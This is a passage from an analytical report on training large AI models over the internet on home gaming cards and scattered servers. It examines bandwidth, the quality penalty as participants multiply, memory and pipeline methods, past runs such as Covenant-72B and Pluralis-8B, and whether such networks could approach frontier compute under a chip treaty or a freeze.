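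Epoch AI does a similar calculation for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained over the internet. Its computers worked independently for 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging 8-bit numbers. Sending only a quarter of the numbers, at 4 bits each, would allow a model eight times as large in the same 7 minutes. Overlapping communication with computation would roughly double the size again. Since the compute for a well-trained model grows with the square of its size, a model 16 times as large would take about 256 times the compute, or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to limit decentralized training soon, but warns that nobody has tried all the methods together at scale and that some will probably fail.

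That conclusion is more convincing for servers than for homes. By the formula, exchanging 10 billion 8-bit numbers in 7 minutes requires about 380 Mbps, six times Epoch AI's figure for a home upload. At 60 Mbps, the exchange would have taken 44 minutes, longer than the computation it interrupted. Households would therefore use up much of this room for growth just to match INTELLECT-1.

Long fairly replies that idle time matters less when the hardware is already paid for, provided the network as a whole gets through enough work. A data center that computes only half the time wastes a lot of money, but the same idle time on a gaming card costs its owner almost nothing.

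### More participants, worse models

The bigger problem is that quality falls as the number of participants rises, even when total compute stays the same. Epoch AI's estimates in the previous section put this penalty at a factor of 1.5 in compute for eight participants and 6 for 10,000. The 1.5 comes from experiments by Charles and colleagues, who trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight participants. With eight, loss was 3.9 percent higher than with ordinary data parallelism for the smallest model and 1.1 percent higher for the 2.4-billion-parameter model. They also trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, but with at most four participants. With four, loss was 0.2 to 0.3 percent higher than with data parallelism, and with two it was slightly lower.

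A loss that is 1 percent higher sounds negligible. It isn't, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Charles and colleagues fitted this law to their results, where N is the number of parameters and M the number of participants:

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

Compute grows with the square of N, so multiplying compute by k divides the loss by k^0.049. To cancel the M term, a project has to multiply its compute by M^(0.0116/0.049), or about M^0.24. For eight participants that is a factor of 1.6, close to Epoch AI's figure. For 10,000 it is nearly 9, somewhat worse than Epoch AI's 6.

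Both estimates for 10,000 participants assume that every eightfold increase in participants multiplies the penalty by the same factor as the first did. In Epoch AI's estimate, which it calls naive, the penalty grows by a factor of 1.5 from 8 participants to 64, again from 64 to 512, and so on. The experiments stopped at eight participants, and 10,000 is more than a thousand times the largest number tested. Both estimates also use a penalty measured with an exchange every 30 steps and little compression, while a home network would exchange far less often and compress heavily.

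In July 2026 Horoi and colleagues trained small models with up to 128 participants, which they believe is well beyond the 16 to 20 of earlier work. They used DiLoCo and their own variant, IsoLoCo. The table shows the loss relative to ordinary data parallelism with the same compute.

| | 1 participant | 8 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 178 million parameters | −0.4% | +2.4% | +10.9% | +16.5% |
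| IsoLoCo, 178 million | −1.4% | +0.3% | +6.3% | +9.7% |
| DiLoCo, 512 million | −0.1% | +1.6% | +8.7% | not tested |
| IsoLoCo, 512 million | −1.7% | −0.9% | +3.2% | not tested |

The penalty grows more with each eightfold increase in participants. For the smaller model under DiLoCo, going from 1 participant to 8 added 2.8 percentage points to the loss, and going from 8 to 64 added 8.5. Under Epoch AI's assumption, the two increases would be about equal.

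The same experiments allow a rough conversion of loss into compute. With data parallelism, the 178-million-parameter model's loss was 9.4 percent higher than that of the 512-million-parameter model, which took about eight times the compute. A loss gap of that size is therefore worth about a factor of eight in compute. By this measure, IsoLoCo with 128 participants wasted about seven-eighths of the smaller model's compute, a penalty of about eight, and plain DiLoCo's penalty was on the order of 30. Epoch AI's rule predicts a penalty of 2.6 for 128 participants, and even its prediction for 10,000 participants is lower than IsoLoCo's penalty at 128.

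A real project might do better than this, for two reasons. First, the penalty was smaller for the larger model, and both models were hundreds of times smaller than any that would matter at the frontier. Second, the methods are improving. IsoLoCo splits each averaged change into separate directions, a few of which are usually much stronger than the rest, and resets them all to the same average strength. Nearly all of its gain came from weakening the strongest directions. Combining it with Muon, a newer algorithm for the training steps between exchanges, lowered the loss by another 0.9 percent at 128 participants.

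Part of the penalty, however, probably comes from each participant's small batch, which a better averaging rule can't fix. Researchers usually keep the total batch the same and divide it among the participants, so each one's share shrinks as more people join. With 128 participants, each computer in the smaller-model runs had 4,096 tokens per step, or two passages of text. Its gradients were noisy, and it took 30 steps before averaging its changes with the others'. If 100,000 participants divided up DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, each would get 630, about a page of text.

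Giving each participant more text makes the total batch larger, but this soon stops helping. Charles and colleagues estimate that the best total batch only doubles when the number of participants grows eightfold. The 2023 DiLoCo experiments exceeded that rate by giving each participant a fixed amount of work. With 64 participants, training used eight times as much compute and data as with eight, but perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96. A single participant that trained eight times as long reached 14.72 with an eighth of the compute used by the 64.

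In DiLoCo, everyone waits for the slowest participant, which would be a serious problem in a network of home computers that people switch off without warning. In Google's more recent version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), a central server goes ahead once a minimum number of participants have reported, and it gives more weight to those that processed more text. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that failed at random, the share of time spent on useful work rose from 40 percent with one group of chips to 86 percent with 16 groups. A volunteer project would need something similar, but the participants here were large groups of data-center chips, and having at most 16 of them keeps the averaging penalty small.

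### Single cards and eight-chip servers

The biggest disadvantage of gaming cards compared with other scattered hardware is the number of participants they require. A server with eight H100s counts as one participant because its chips exchange data over fast internal links and can share one large batch at every step. It is as fast as about 80 gaming cards of the RTX 4080 class. For the same computing power, a project could therefore have about 1,250 participants using these servers or 100,000 using single cards in separate homes.

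Under Epoch AI's rule, the servers would need about 4 times the compute of a data center to reach the same quality, and the single cards about 9 times. The previous section's middle case came to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Dividing by 9 gives the equivalent of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in a data center, which is below the treaty draft's limit of 10^24. The 2026 results suggest that the penalty for single cards would be higher than 9, though nobody has tested anything close to 100,000 participants. A larger model would reduce the penalty by an unknown amount.

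Recruiting more participants might not help much. When Horoi and colleagues went from 64 participants to 128 with IsoLoCo on the smaller model, the added penalty was equivalent to a roughly twofold loss of compute, which cancelled the benefit of doubling the hardware. On the 512-million-parameter model, going from 32 to 64 participants had a smaller penalty, a loss of about 1.4-fold, so the additional machines still helped. Such a network seems to need a larger model as it grows, or new participants stop contributing anything.

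Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, leave open whether low-communication methods can keep up with the frontier, and point out that large companies can quickly adopt any improvement that suits them. Under a construction moratorium, better versions of DiLoCo would help those companies link their existing data centers. The penalty nearly disappears in that setting because there are few participants and the connections are fast.

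A volunteer project could reduce its penalty by keeping fewer full copies of the model, with a hundred or so homes sharing each copy and acting as a single participant. Any large model would have to be split across gaming cards anyway, because each card has limited memory.

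## Memory: training a model too large for any one card

A card that trains a full copy of a model needs memory for the model and several other sets of numbers, including gradients. This limits an RTX 4090, with 24 GB, to about 1 billion parameters and an RTX 5090, with 32 GB, to about 1.5 billion. Training a model near the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would require each gaming card to hold a small piece of the model, and the cards would then have to exchange more than gradients.

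### What a card has to hold

During each training step, a card needs space for four numbers per parameter: the parameter itself, its gradient, and two running statistics used by the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates). At 4 bytes (32 bits) per number, that is 16 bytes per parameter. Doing the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers saves time but not memory, because the card normally keeps a 32-bit master copy of the parameters as well as the 16-bit working copy.

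At 16 bytes each, 1.5 billion parameters fill 24 GB and 2 billion fill 32 GB. That leaves no space for activations, the intermediate results of running text through the model, which the card reuses to compute the gradient. Activations grow with the amount of text. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) split a 2-billion-parameter model over eight H100s and reports peak memory of 9.7 GB for passages of 8,000 tokens and 36.5 GB for 16,000. The limits of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters assume short passages, with a quarter to a third of the card's memory set aside for activations.

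Developers can fit a larger model on a card by discarding most activations and recomputing them later, which adds about a third to the arithmetic. They can also keep the optimizer's statistics and the master copy in the computer's ordinary memory, leaving only 4 bytes per parameter on the card. The table shows how many parameters fit before allowing for activations or other working memory.

| | Bytes per parameter on the card | 24 GB card | 32 GB card |
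|---|---|---|---|
| Training, everything on the card | 16 | 1.5 billion | 2 billion |
| Training, optimizer in ordinary memory | 4 | 6 billion | 8 billion |
| Running the model in 16-bit numbers | 2 | 12 billion | 16 billion |
| Running the model in 4-bit numbers | 0.5 | 48 billion | 64 billion |

Running a model takes far less memory than training it because it needs no gradients or optimizer, and the parameters can be stored at much lower precision. The second row also requires 12 bytes of ordinary memory per parameter, or 72 GB for 6 billion parameters, while most gaming computers have 16 or 32 GB. Pluralis used both methods in a 2026 training run on volunteers' cards and required at least 80 GB of ordinary memory (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*).

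### Why every card can't have its own copy

Data parallelism, including DiLoCo, gives every participant a full copy of the model. One training copy of DeepSeek-V3 needs 10.7 terabytes, which would fill about 450 RTX 4090s, or 110 if the optimizer state were kept in ordinary memory. To run the model without training it, fourteen of these cards could barely hold it in 4-bit form. The compression methods in the previous section don't help because they reduce the data a card sends, not the data it stores.

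A computer could also keep the entire model in ordinary memory and load one piece at a time onto the card. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four layers as wide as those in GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. This method used up to 190 GB of ordinary memory and took 273 minutes per batch, compared with 168 minutes when several machines shared the layers. With narrower layers, loading from ordinary memory was faster, but each computer still needs space for the whole model.

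Data centers usually spread each layer over many chips, which must then exchange data at every layer. Long's *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) gives this as the main reason large-model training needs links approaching a terabyte per second. For home connections, the more promising approach is to keep each layer whole and give different layers to different cards. Long notes that one layer of Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, takes only about 2 GB when stored as 16-bit numbers. Training that layer would take about 16 GB, which fits in an RTX 4090's memory.

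### Passing activations down a pipeline

This arrangement is called pipeline parallelism. Suppose four homes divide a 32-layer model, with eight layers each.

1. The first card turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. It runs the vectors through its eight layers and sends the resulting activations to the second card.
2. The second and third cards do the same with their layers.
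3. The fourth card finishes the calculation, predicts each next token and measures the error.
4. The fourth card works backwards through its own layers to find their gradient. It then sends the third card a gradient for the activations it received, which shows how a change in each of those numbers would have changed the error.
5. The third, second and first cards repeat this in turn, and each updates its own layers.

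No card holds the whole model. The first card starts on a new passage while the others are still processing earlier ones, to avoid idle time.

The activations are slow to send because they are large. For a model with a width (the length of its vectors) of 5,120 and a passage of 4,096 tokens, each card has to send 671 million bits to the next, which takes 11 seconds at 60 Mbps, and an equally large gradient comes back. In the Pluralis run, a volunteer's card needed only about 0.3 seconds to compute its part of such a passage. Exchanging data less often, as DiLoCo does, doesn't help here because the second card can't begin until the first card's results arrive.

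### The square-cube law

Widening a model adds computation faster than it adds traffic between cards. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law, and they derive it from a simplified pipeline in which each card multiplies an n × n grid of activations by an n × n grid of parameters. The result has n² numbers, and each takes n multiplications to compute, so the card does n³ multiplications and sends n² numbers. Going from n = 2 to n = 4 raises the multiplications from 8 to 64, but the numbers sent only from 4 to 16. Each doubling of the width therefore halves the traffic for a given amount of computation.

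Real language models behave similarly. A layer of width d has roughly 12d² parameters, and the card uses each of them for every token but sends only d numbers per token in each direction. Computation per number sent therefore grows with the width and the number of layers on the card.

The next table applies this to an RTX 4080-class card running at 20 percent efficiency, or 20 trillion useful FLOP per second. It assumes 16-bit activations and 6 FLOP per parameter per token for the forward and backward passes combined.

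| Layers on the card | Width | Parameters on the card | Upload speed that keeps the card busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 0.2 billion | 2,200 Mbps |
| 1 | 12,288 (GPT-3) | 1.8 billion | 720 Mbps |
| 9 | 4,096 | 1.8 billion | 240 Mbps |

Tripling the width cuts the required bandwidth to a third, as the law predicts, but takes nine times the memory. A card holding nine narrow layers uses the same memory as a card holding one wide layer and needs a third of the bandwidth. Widening the model therefore helps gaming cards only until their memory is full. After that, each card holds fewer layers, and traffic per FLOP goes up. Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models make internet training easier, which is true if the number of layers per card stays fixed. They acknowledge that memory limits that number, so a larger model also needs a longer pipeline.

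Ryabinin and colleagues tested the law on older V100 data-center cards, each holding one layer and connected at 500 Mbps. The cards were busy 18 percent of the time with a small model, 32 percent at a width of 4,096 and 82 percent at GPT-3's width. A typical home upload is about an eighth as fast as those connections, so home pipelines would still need to compress their activations.

### SWARM and Protocol Models

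An ordinary pipeline stops if one card leaves, and it runs only as fast as its slowest card. In SWARM, Ryabinin and colleagues' method, several cards hold copies of each stage, which is one card's share of the layers. Small programs called trainers send each passage to one card per stage, choosing faster cards more often and skipping failed ones. Every few minutes, cards can move from a stage with spare capacity to one that is falling behind.

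Ryabinin and colleagues trained a model for about four weeks on 400 low-power T4 cards, rented from a cloud company that could reclaim them at any time. The model learned about as well as the same model trained conventionally on 128 faster A100 chips. It had only about 1 billion parameters, though, because each card used the same parameters for 16 layers in a row. Each card therefore did the computation of 16 layers with the memory and network traffic of one, which suits a slow network. In speed tests, this shared design reached 92 percent of the throughput possible with a perfect network, compared with 46 percent for a standard design without sharing.

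Pluralis's Protocol Models, described by Ramasinghe and colleagues, reduce the traffic between cards. Rounding activations aggressively is risky because each layer's errors feed into the next and can, in theory, grow exponentially with depth. The Pluralis method instead uses the fact that each layer adds its output to the vector it received. If the matrices that produce those outputs can change the vector only in the same 40 directions, then 40 numbers describe everything the layers have added, even if the vector has 4,096. The sending card subtracts the token's starting vector, most of which the receiving card can look up, and sends the 40 coordinates. The receiving card then rebuilds the full vector exactly. Gradients going the other way shrink by the same factor of about 100, which would cut the 2,200 Mbps in the table above to 22.

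The compressed pipeline processed 592 tokens per second in a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, one layer per 24 GB card and simulated 80 Mbps links. The same model processed 603 over data-center links and 36 over the slow links without compression. After 12 hours of training on Wikipedia text, the compressed version had a perplexity of 23.01, against 23.08 for the data-center version. Ramasinghe and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-type model on 64 cloud cards in four regions of the world, with links of 60 to 350 Mbps. It trained about as fast as a version in one region, while the uncompressed version was 13 times slower.

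The compression is lossless in that the activations arrive intact, but it restricts the model's layers to writing in only 40 directions. Pluralis used a later version of the method to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters in place of a conventional model of about 12 billion. The best evidence that the restriction does little harm comes from a small model of 640 million parameters, which Ramasinghe and colleagues trained on 12 billion tokens, the usual amount for its size. It did slightly better than the uncompressed version.

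### Splitting up experts, or training each block alone

DeepSeek-V3 is too large to train even with one layer per card. It has 61 layers, so the average layer has 11 billion parameters and takes up 44 GB in training, even if the optimizer is stored elsewhere. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that most of these parameters belong to small parallel networks within a layer, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The natural way to divide such a layer is to put its experts on different machines, as the volunteer-computing method Learning@home (2020) and the newer SPES protocol (2025) do, according to Epoch AI. Long argues that this suits volunteers because losing a card would have the same effect as switching off experts at random, which developers sometimes do during training anyway.

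Spreading a model's experts across machines creates more traffic than a pipeline does, because each token has to reach its experts and return at every layer, and each expert does little work on it. Ryabinin and colleagues say that Learning@home needs at least 1 gigabit per second, far more than a typical home upload speed. Other projects train experts or whole branches of a model separately and combine them afterwards, but Toth and Oprisa (2026) point out in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* that these pieces are often as large as full models.

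BlockTrain, from Toth and Oprisa at the start-up Spheroid Labs, aims to remove the exchange of activations during training. Each worker trains one block of layers on its own task. The block is given the preceding text and a noisy version of the correct answer, and learns to recover the answer. Different blocks learn to handle different amounts of noise. The finished model starts from pure noise, which the blocks remove one after another. Since no block has to wait for another during training, workers exchange only occasional updates to their own blocks.

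The published tests are tiny. The main model had 12 layers and about 40 million parameters, and it predicted text one byte at a time. Trained on a single GPU, it reached a loss of 1.359, about 3 percent worse than a conventional model's 1.32. Six workers in one eight-GPU server reached 1.385. Over the public internet, Toth and Oprisa ran three data-center machines for 12 short rounds, which cut the loss from 5.58 to 1.81. The 75.8-billion-parameter model in the abstract had random weights and served only to measure speed.

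Cutting the model into smaller blocks also made it worse. In short runs, it reached a loss of 2.20 when split into three blocks of four layers and 2.73 when split into twelve blocks of one layer. This is a bad sign for gaming cards, which would have room for only a few layers of a large model. Toth and Oprisa also claim that a worker needs about 500 times less memory than the full model's 100.54 GiB, but by their own figures the three blocks take 0.198 GiB each, or about 0.6 GiB in total, far short of that figure.

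### What long pipelines cost

Every boundary between cards adds a delay that compression can't remove. When Ryabinin and colleagues added 100 milliseconds, roughly the delay between continents, the share of time their cards were busy fell from 82 to 60 percent for a model with layers as wide as GPT-3's. In a pipeline of 110 homes with 30 milliseconds between neighbors, each passage would spend about 6.6 seconds in transit there and back, so the cards could stay busy only if many passages were in progress at once. In Pluralis's run, which had seven stages, the volunteers' cards were busy less than half the time, partly because Pluralis kept spare cards in each stage.

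Those spares matter because a stage that loses its cards holds up all the others. In a simulation based on 32 hours of real departures, SWARM's rebalancing kept throughput at 96 percent of the best possible, compared with 83 percent without it. Throughput fell as the number of stages rose from 4 to 32, because it became more likely that one of them would lose several cards at once.

Joining is slow as well. A volunteer's card in the Pluralis run started from an old copy of its stage and spent 500 training steps catching up, about seven hours at roughly 50 seconds a step, before its work counted towards the shared model. A card lent for eight hours each night would contribute about one hour of useful training if it had to catch up every time. Pluralis's own servers avoided the wait by downloading a fresh copy quickly, and a different design might shorten it for everyone.

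To keep out slow members, Pluralis admitted only cards with at least 24 GB of memory, download speeds of at least 200 Mbps and delays of at most 80 milliseconds. The memory rule alone excludes the RTX 4080 and 5080, along with most of the 20 million cards in the middle estimate. A project could admit smaller cards and give them fewer layers, but this would lengthen its pipeline. Pluralis also ran the first and last stages on its own servers.

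In return, a pipeline reduces the averaging penalty. If 100 to 200 cards shared each copy of the model, the middle case's 100,000 cards would hold 500 to 1,000 copies, and by Epoch AI's rule the penalty would fall from about 9 to between 3 and 4. The project's 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP would then be worth about 1.6 × 10^24 in a data center, which moves it from slightly below the treaty draft's limit to slightly above it. But nobody has trained with hundreds of copies of a stage. Pluralis stopped at 16 copies of its last stage, even though that stage was the bottleneck, because it expected more copies to drift apart and slow the learning.

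*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), another Pluralis paper, calls decentralized pipeline training "now well established". That is fair for models of around 8 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-V3 is nearly 80 times larger. Researchers are also still changing the basic design. *ResBM* (2026) proposes a new kind of model for slow pipelines, and a team is building it into a decentralized training system called IOTA. It is unclear how much Pluralis's compression harms training at larger sizes, because its 2026 data-center comparison run used the same compression. Pluralis used 40 directions for a model 2,048 wide and about 51 for one 5,120 wide, and Avraham and colleagues say two models are too few to establish a trend.

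## How large decentralized training has become, and how far it could grow

Covenant-72B is the largest model with published test results that anyone has pretrained over the internet. Training it took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and all of it came from data-center chips. The largest run that included gaming cards was about fifteen times smaller.

### The runs so far

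The largest decentralized training runs have used only data-center servers, located in different places. The table lists the main pretraining runs, with compute estimated at 6 FLOP per parameter per token where the organizers published no total.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Participants | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14, pre-approved | Data-center: 8 H100s each |
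| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 3 × 10^23 | Pre-approved | Almost certainly data-center |
| Node0-7.5B (Pluralis) | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | Over 1,700 cards | Consumer-grade |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 5 × 10^23 | 17 on average, open to anyone | Data-center: at least 8 B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10^22 | About 60 at a time, plus 44 company servers | Gaming, workstation and data-center cards |
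| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 5 × 10^21 | Open to volunteers | Mixed |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | – | – | Consumer cards only a later aim |

The early models were weak. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for several of them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects where guessing scores about 25 percent. INTELLECT-1 got 32.7 percent and Consilience 24.2, while LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller Meta model from 2023 trained on twice as much text as INTELLECT-1, got 41.7. Decentralization may not fully explain the low scores, since Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1's overall ability close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period trained with a similar amount of compute.

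Covenant-72B did much better. It scored 67.1 percent, compared with 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5 for K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained on an ordinary cluster. It scored slightly below both on some other tests, and after fine-tuning for chat it solved 63.9 percent of grade-school math problems, compared with 79.0 percent for K2. So the best decentralized model of early 2026 was about as good as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Covenant-72B used a little over half as much compute, but training data had improved in the meantime, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled.

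Each participant in training Covenant-72B used a server with eight B200s, which Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, misleadingly described as commodity hardware. Such a server has the 16-bit speed of about 86 RTX 5090s, or 18 H100s, so it would exceed the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for private hardware. The network as a whole averaged about 135 B200s. Memory was the obstacle to using gaming cards, because every participant held a full copy of the model. Home-like internet speeds were not an obstacle, since exchanging updates took 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computing, with uploads capped at 110 Mbps.

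Pluralis-8B is the best test of consumer hardware so far, though only some of its machines had consumer cards. Of the 330 machines that contributors brought, 55 percent had RTX 4090s or 5090s, which are gaming cards. The rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-center card. By late June, machines with gaming cards had fallen to about 40 percent of those connected at any moment. The median contributor's machine had 504 GB of RAM, far more than a gaming computer, which suggests that many of the gaming cards were in rented servers. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* confirms that its runs combine home GPUs with cloud servers and machines from small operators who sell time on GPU marketplaces.

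Pluralis also supplied much of the computing. Its servers ran the first and last stages of the model, which had 30 percent of the pooled speed, and made up about a quarter of the machines in the five middle stages. If its middle-stage servers were about as fast as the other machines there, Pluralis provided roughly half of the total speed, and gaming cards provided a quarter at most.

Avraham and colleagues compared Pluralis-8B's training loss with that of a data-center run using the same compression. The data-center run's loss was slightly lower over the 27,000 steps it lasted. The team wasn't trying to build a competitive model. Pluralis-8B was trained on a quarter as much text as LLaMA-2-7B, and its training ended after 60,000 of a planned 154,900 steps.

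Purely consumer projects have been smaller still. Pluralis says more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs around the world trained its 2025 model, but they processed only 36.6 billion tokens. *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes a 2021 run in which volunteers took 22 days to finish a job that would have taken eight V100 data-center chips over three months. The whole volunteer network was therefore about as fast as 33 V100s.

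Hardly any projects are moving towards larger training runs on home machines. *Orion-100B*, from the start-up Macrocosmos, lists "consumer-class peers" as something to add eventually. Pluralis-13B, the most recent run in the table, was a short test of new software.

### How fast they have grown

Epoch AI calculates that the compute used in decentralized training runs has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year. Much of the faster growth is due to how small decentralized runs were at the start. A run 600,000 times smaller than the largest in Epoch AI's survey would take about 10^18 FLOP, which one RTX 4080 could do in 14 hours.

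Growth since then looks slower. Compute rose eightfold from INTELLECT-1 in December 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, or about fivefold a year, which is no faster than the frontier. This rate is based on only two runs, and a compute figure for Orion-100B could change it. Compute for the runs with gaming cards grew faster, rising 19-fold in the nine months from Node0-7.5B to Pluralis-8B, although Pluralis-8B had far fewer contributors.

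Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that decentralized runs will probably never rival the compute of frontier runs, though they may get closer than they are now. He has followed the subject for years, and his forecasts have held up reasonably well. In an earlier issue, he predicted a run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025, and Covenant-72B was in training by then.

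The present gap between decentralized training and frontier data centers may also be wider than the usual figure. Epoch AI puts the effective speed of the network that trained Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 1/300 that of a frontier data center. But Lidin and colleagues report that each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens in a round of just over 21 minutes. For 17 participants, that works out to about 7 × 10^16 useful FLOP per second, less than 1/4,000 of the data center's speed. Epoch AI's figure almost exactly matches the peak 8-bit speed of the 24 participants active on average, so it probably leaves out the losses that Epoch AI subtracts for the data center.

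### Folding@home and Bitcoin as upper limits

Epoch AI thinks decentralized networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, enough to put 50 to 5,000 times more compute into a single model if the runs also last longer. The low end is based on Folding@home's peak, which would supply about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The high end is based on the Bitcoin network, whose machines Epoch AI values at $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data center of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

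Folding@home is the better guide to what volunteers would do. At its peak it had about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPUs, according to Kryś and colleagues, who estimate that the GPUs did 94 percent of the work. Gaming cards are much faster now. If volunteers lent 280,000 RTX 4080-class cards for eight hours a night at 20 percent efficiency, the cards would perform 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. This is about 3 percent of the Grok 4 estimate, before accounting for any efficiency lost by training in many places. Recruiting volunteers would also be harder than it was for Folding@home, which gave each computer a separate job it could finish alone, so a slow or absent machine did not delay the others.

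Bitcoin shows how much hardware people will buy when a network pays them, but most of that hardware is not in homes. Epoch AI based its valuation on the costs of a listed mining company, including $750,000 per megawatt for infrastructure. Professional miners drove out household miners because they had cheaper power and better equipment. They fill warehouses with specialised machines that cannot train AI models. If a network paid for AI training, professionals would probably displace households there too, and their warehouses would be the kind of facility that inspectors look for under a chip treaty.

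### Catching up with a frozen frontier

If decentralized runs grow by a factor *d* each year and frontier runs by a factor *f*, the time to close a gap *G* is:

years = ln(G) ÷ ln(d ÷ f)

With a gap of 1,000, *d* = 20 and *f* = 5, the answer is 5.0 years. Epoch AI gives five and a half, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000. A freeze that held frontier compute still would make *f* equal to 1, and the time would fall to 2.3 years. The result depends heavily on the growth rate:

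| Yearly growth of decentralized runs | Frontier grows fivefold a year | Frontier frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 5.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 10-fold | 10 years | 3.0 years |
| 5-fold | Never | 4.3 years |
| 2-fold | Never | 10 years |

The second column applies to a construction moratorium for as long as companies can still train larger models on the chips they have. The last column applies to a chip treaty, or to a training cap that stopped larger runs. Even then, 2.3 years is optimistic. Epoch AI published its estimate of the gap in December 2025. If the frontier has kept growing fivefold a year since and Covenant-72B is still the decentralized record, the gap is now about 4,500-fold, and closing it at 20-fold annual growth would take 2.8 years. Starting from Pluralis-8B, whose training at least included gaming cards, reaching even the Grok 4 estimate would take 3.2 years at 20-fold growth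 and 6 years at fivefold growth.

A worse problem is that a project growing 20-fold a year would soon reach Epoch AI's upper limits, hitting 50-fold total growth in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8. Epoch AI says the current pace could last three to six years, but those limits give that range at fourfold growth a year, which is how fast the gap closes while the frontier is also moving. With a frozen frontier, a network the size of Folding@home would stop growing well short of Grok 4's scale, and only one closer to the size of Bitcoin's would reach it.

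A run as long as Covenant-72B's but 1,000 times larger would need 135,000 B200s, or three million RTX 4080s running day and night. Growth so far has come mostly from adding data-center servers, which the strictest freeze would take away. Going from 1,700 gaming cards to three million would be harder than going from 14 servers to 17.

A freeze could also speed up the growth of decentralized training. Researchers and investors who had lost access to data centers would turn to it for lack of an alternative, and the first group to match the frozen frontier would own a model that no company could legally surpass. The compute needed to match the frontier would also fall as methods improved. These effects could keep growth above fivefold for a while, but they would not bring in millions of participants.

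### Recruiting and paying participants

Pluralis-8B had more volunteers than it could use. It reached its limit of 60 outside machines within two days of opening to the public, and only 208 of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join got in. Successful applicants waited a median of 5.8 hours, and the rest gave up after a median of eight minutes. Avraham and colleagues set the limit partly because too many participants can disrupt training. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take 17,000 owners, far more than the 612 addresses that applied. However, Pluralis-8B required at least 24 GB of card memory, which kept many people out.

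Volunteers who lend their graphics cards for free also pay for the electricity. RTX 4080s at 20 percent utilization need about 4.4 million kilowatt-hours to perform 10^24 useful FLOP, which costs $890,000 at 20 cents each. H100s at 30 percent utilization need about 650,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs $52,000 if the data center pays 8 cents. Electricity for training at home therefore costs about 17 times as much. The less efficient chip raises the cost by a factor of 4.5, the lower utilization by 1.5 and the higher price of household power by 2.5. If the data center used newer B200s, the difference would be about 27 times. These figures exclude power for cooling and the rest of the computer.

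Split among 17,000 people, the electricity bill is about $50 each over 100 nights, which enthusiasts might not notice. One rich donor could reimburse them, and paying everyone another dollar a night would add $1.7 million. At the scale of Grok 4, the electricity alone would cost about $440 million. If splitting the model over many homes tripled the compute needed, as the previous section's estimates suggest, the bill would exceed $1.3 billion. By comparison, Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million in total.

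Some projects pay participants in cryptocurrency. Covenant AI trained its Covenant-72B model on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing to AI projects. The rewards attract participants quickly, and new ones usually replaced those who left during the Covenant-72B run, but the value of the rewards depends on the price of Bittensor's token. In April 2026 the token fell by 15 percent as Covenant AI announced that it was leaving the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*.

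Pluralis instead plans to give each participant only one piece of the model, so that no one can obtain all of it and contributors could in principle share the revenue. The 2026 run didn't test this, because Pluralis had its own servers in every stage and could have assembled the full model by itself.

### Bad contributions and unreliable machines

A project open to strangers has to assume that some will send useless work to collect a reward and others will try to damage the model. The 2021 volunteer run avoided this problem by admitting only approved people and assuming their calculations were correct.

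Covenant-72B let anyone join and checked their work. In each round, a validator program took some of the participants' updates, applied each one to the model, and measured whether predictions on a small batch of text got better or worse. It kept a running ranking so that one lucky result counted for little. It also gave a negative score to any update that helped less on the participant's assigned text than on other text, since that participant had probably copied someone else's work. The system scaled every update to a typical size before averaging, so no single participant could overwhelm the rest. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work and the network used 16.9 of the updates. Not all of the unused updates were bad, because the organizers deliberately kept some participants in reserve.

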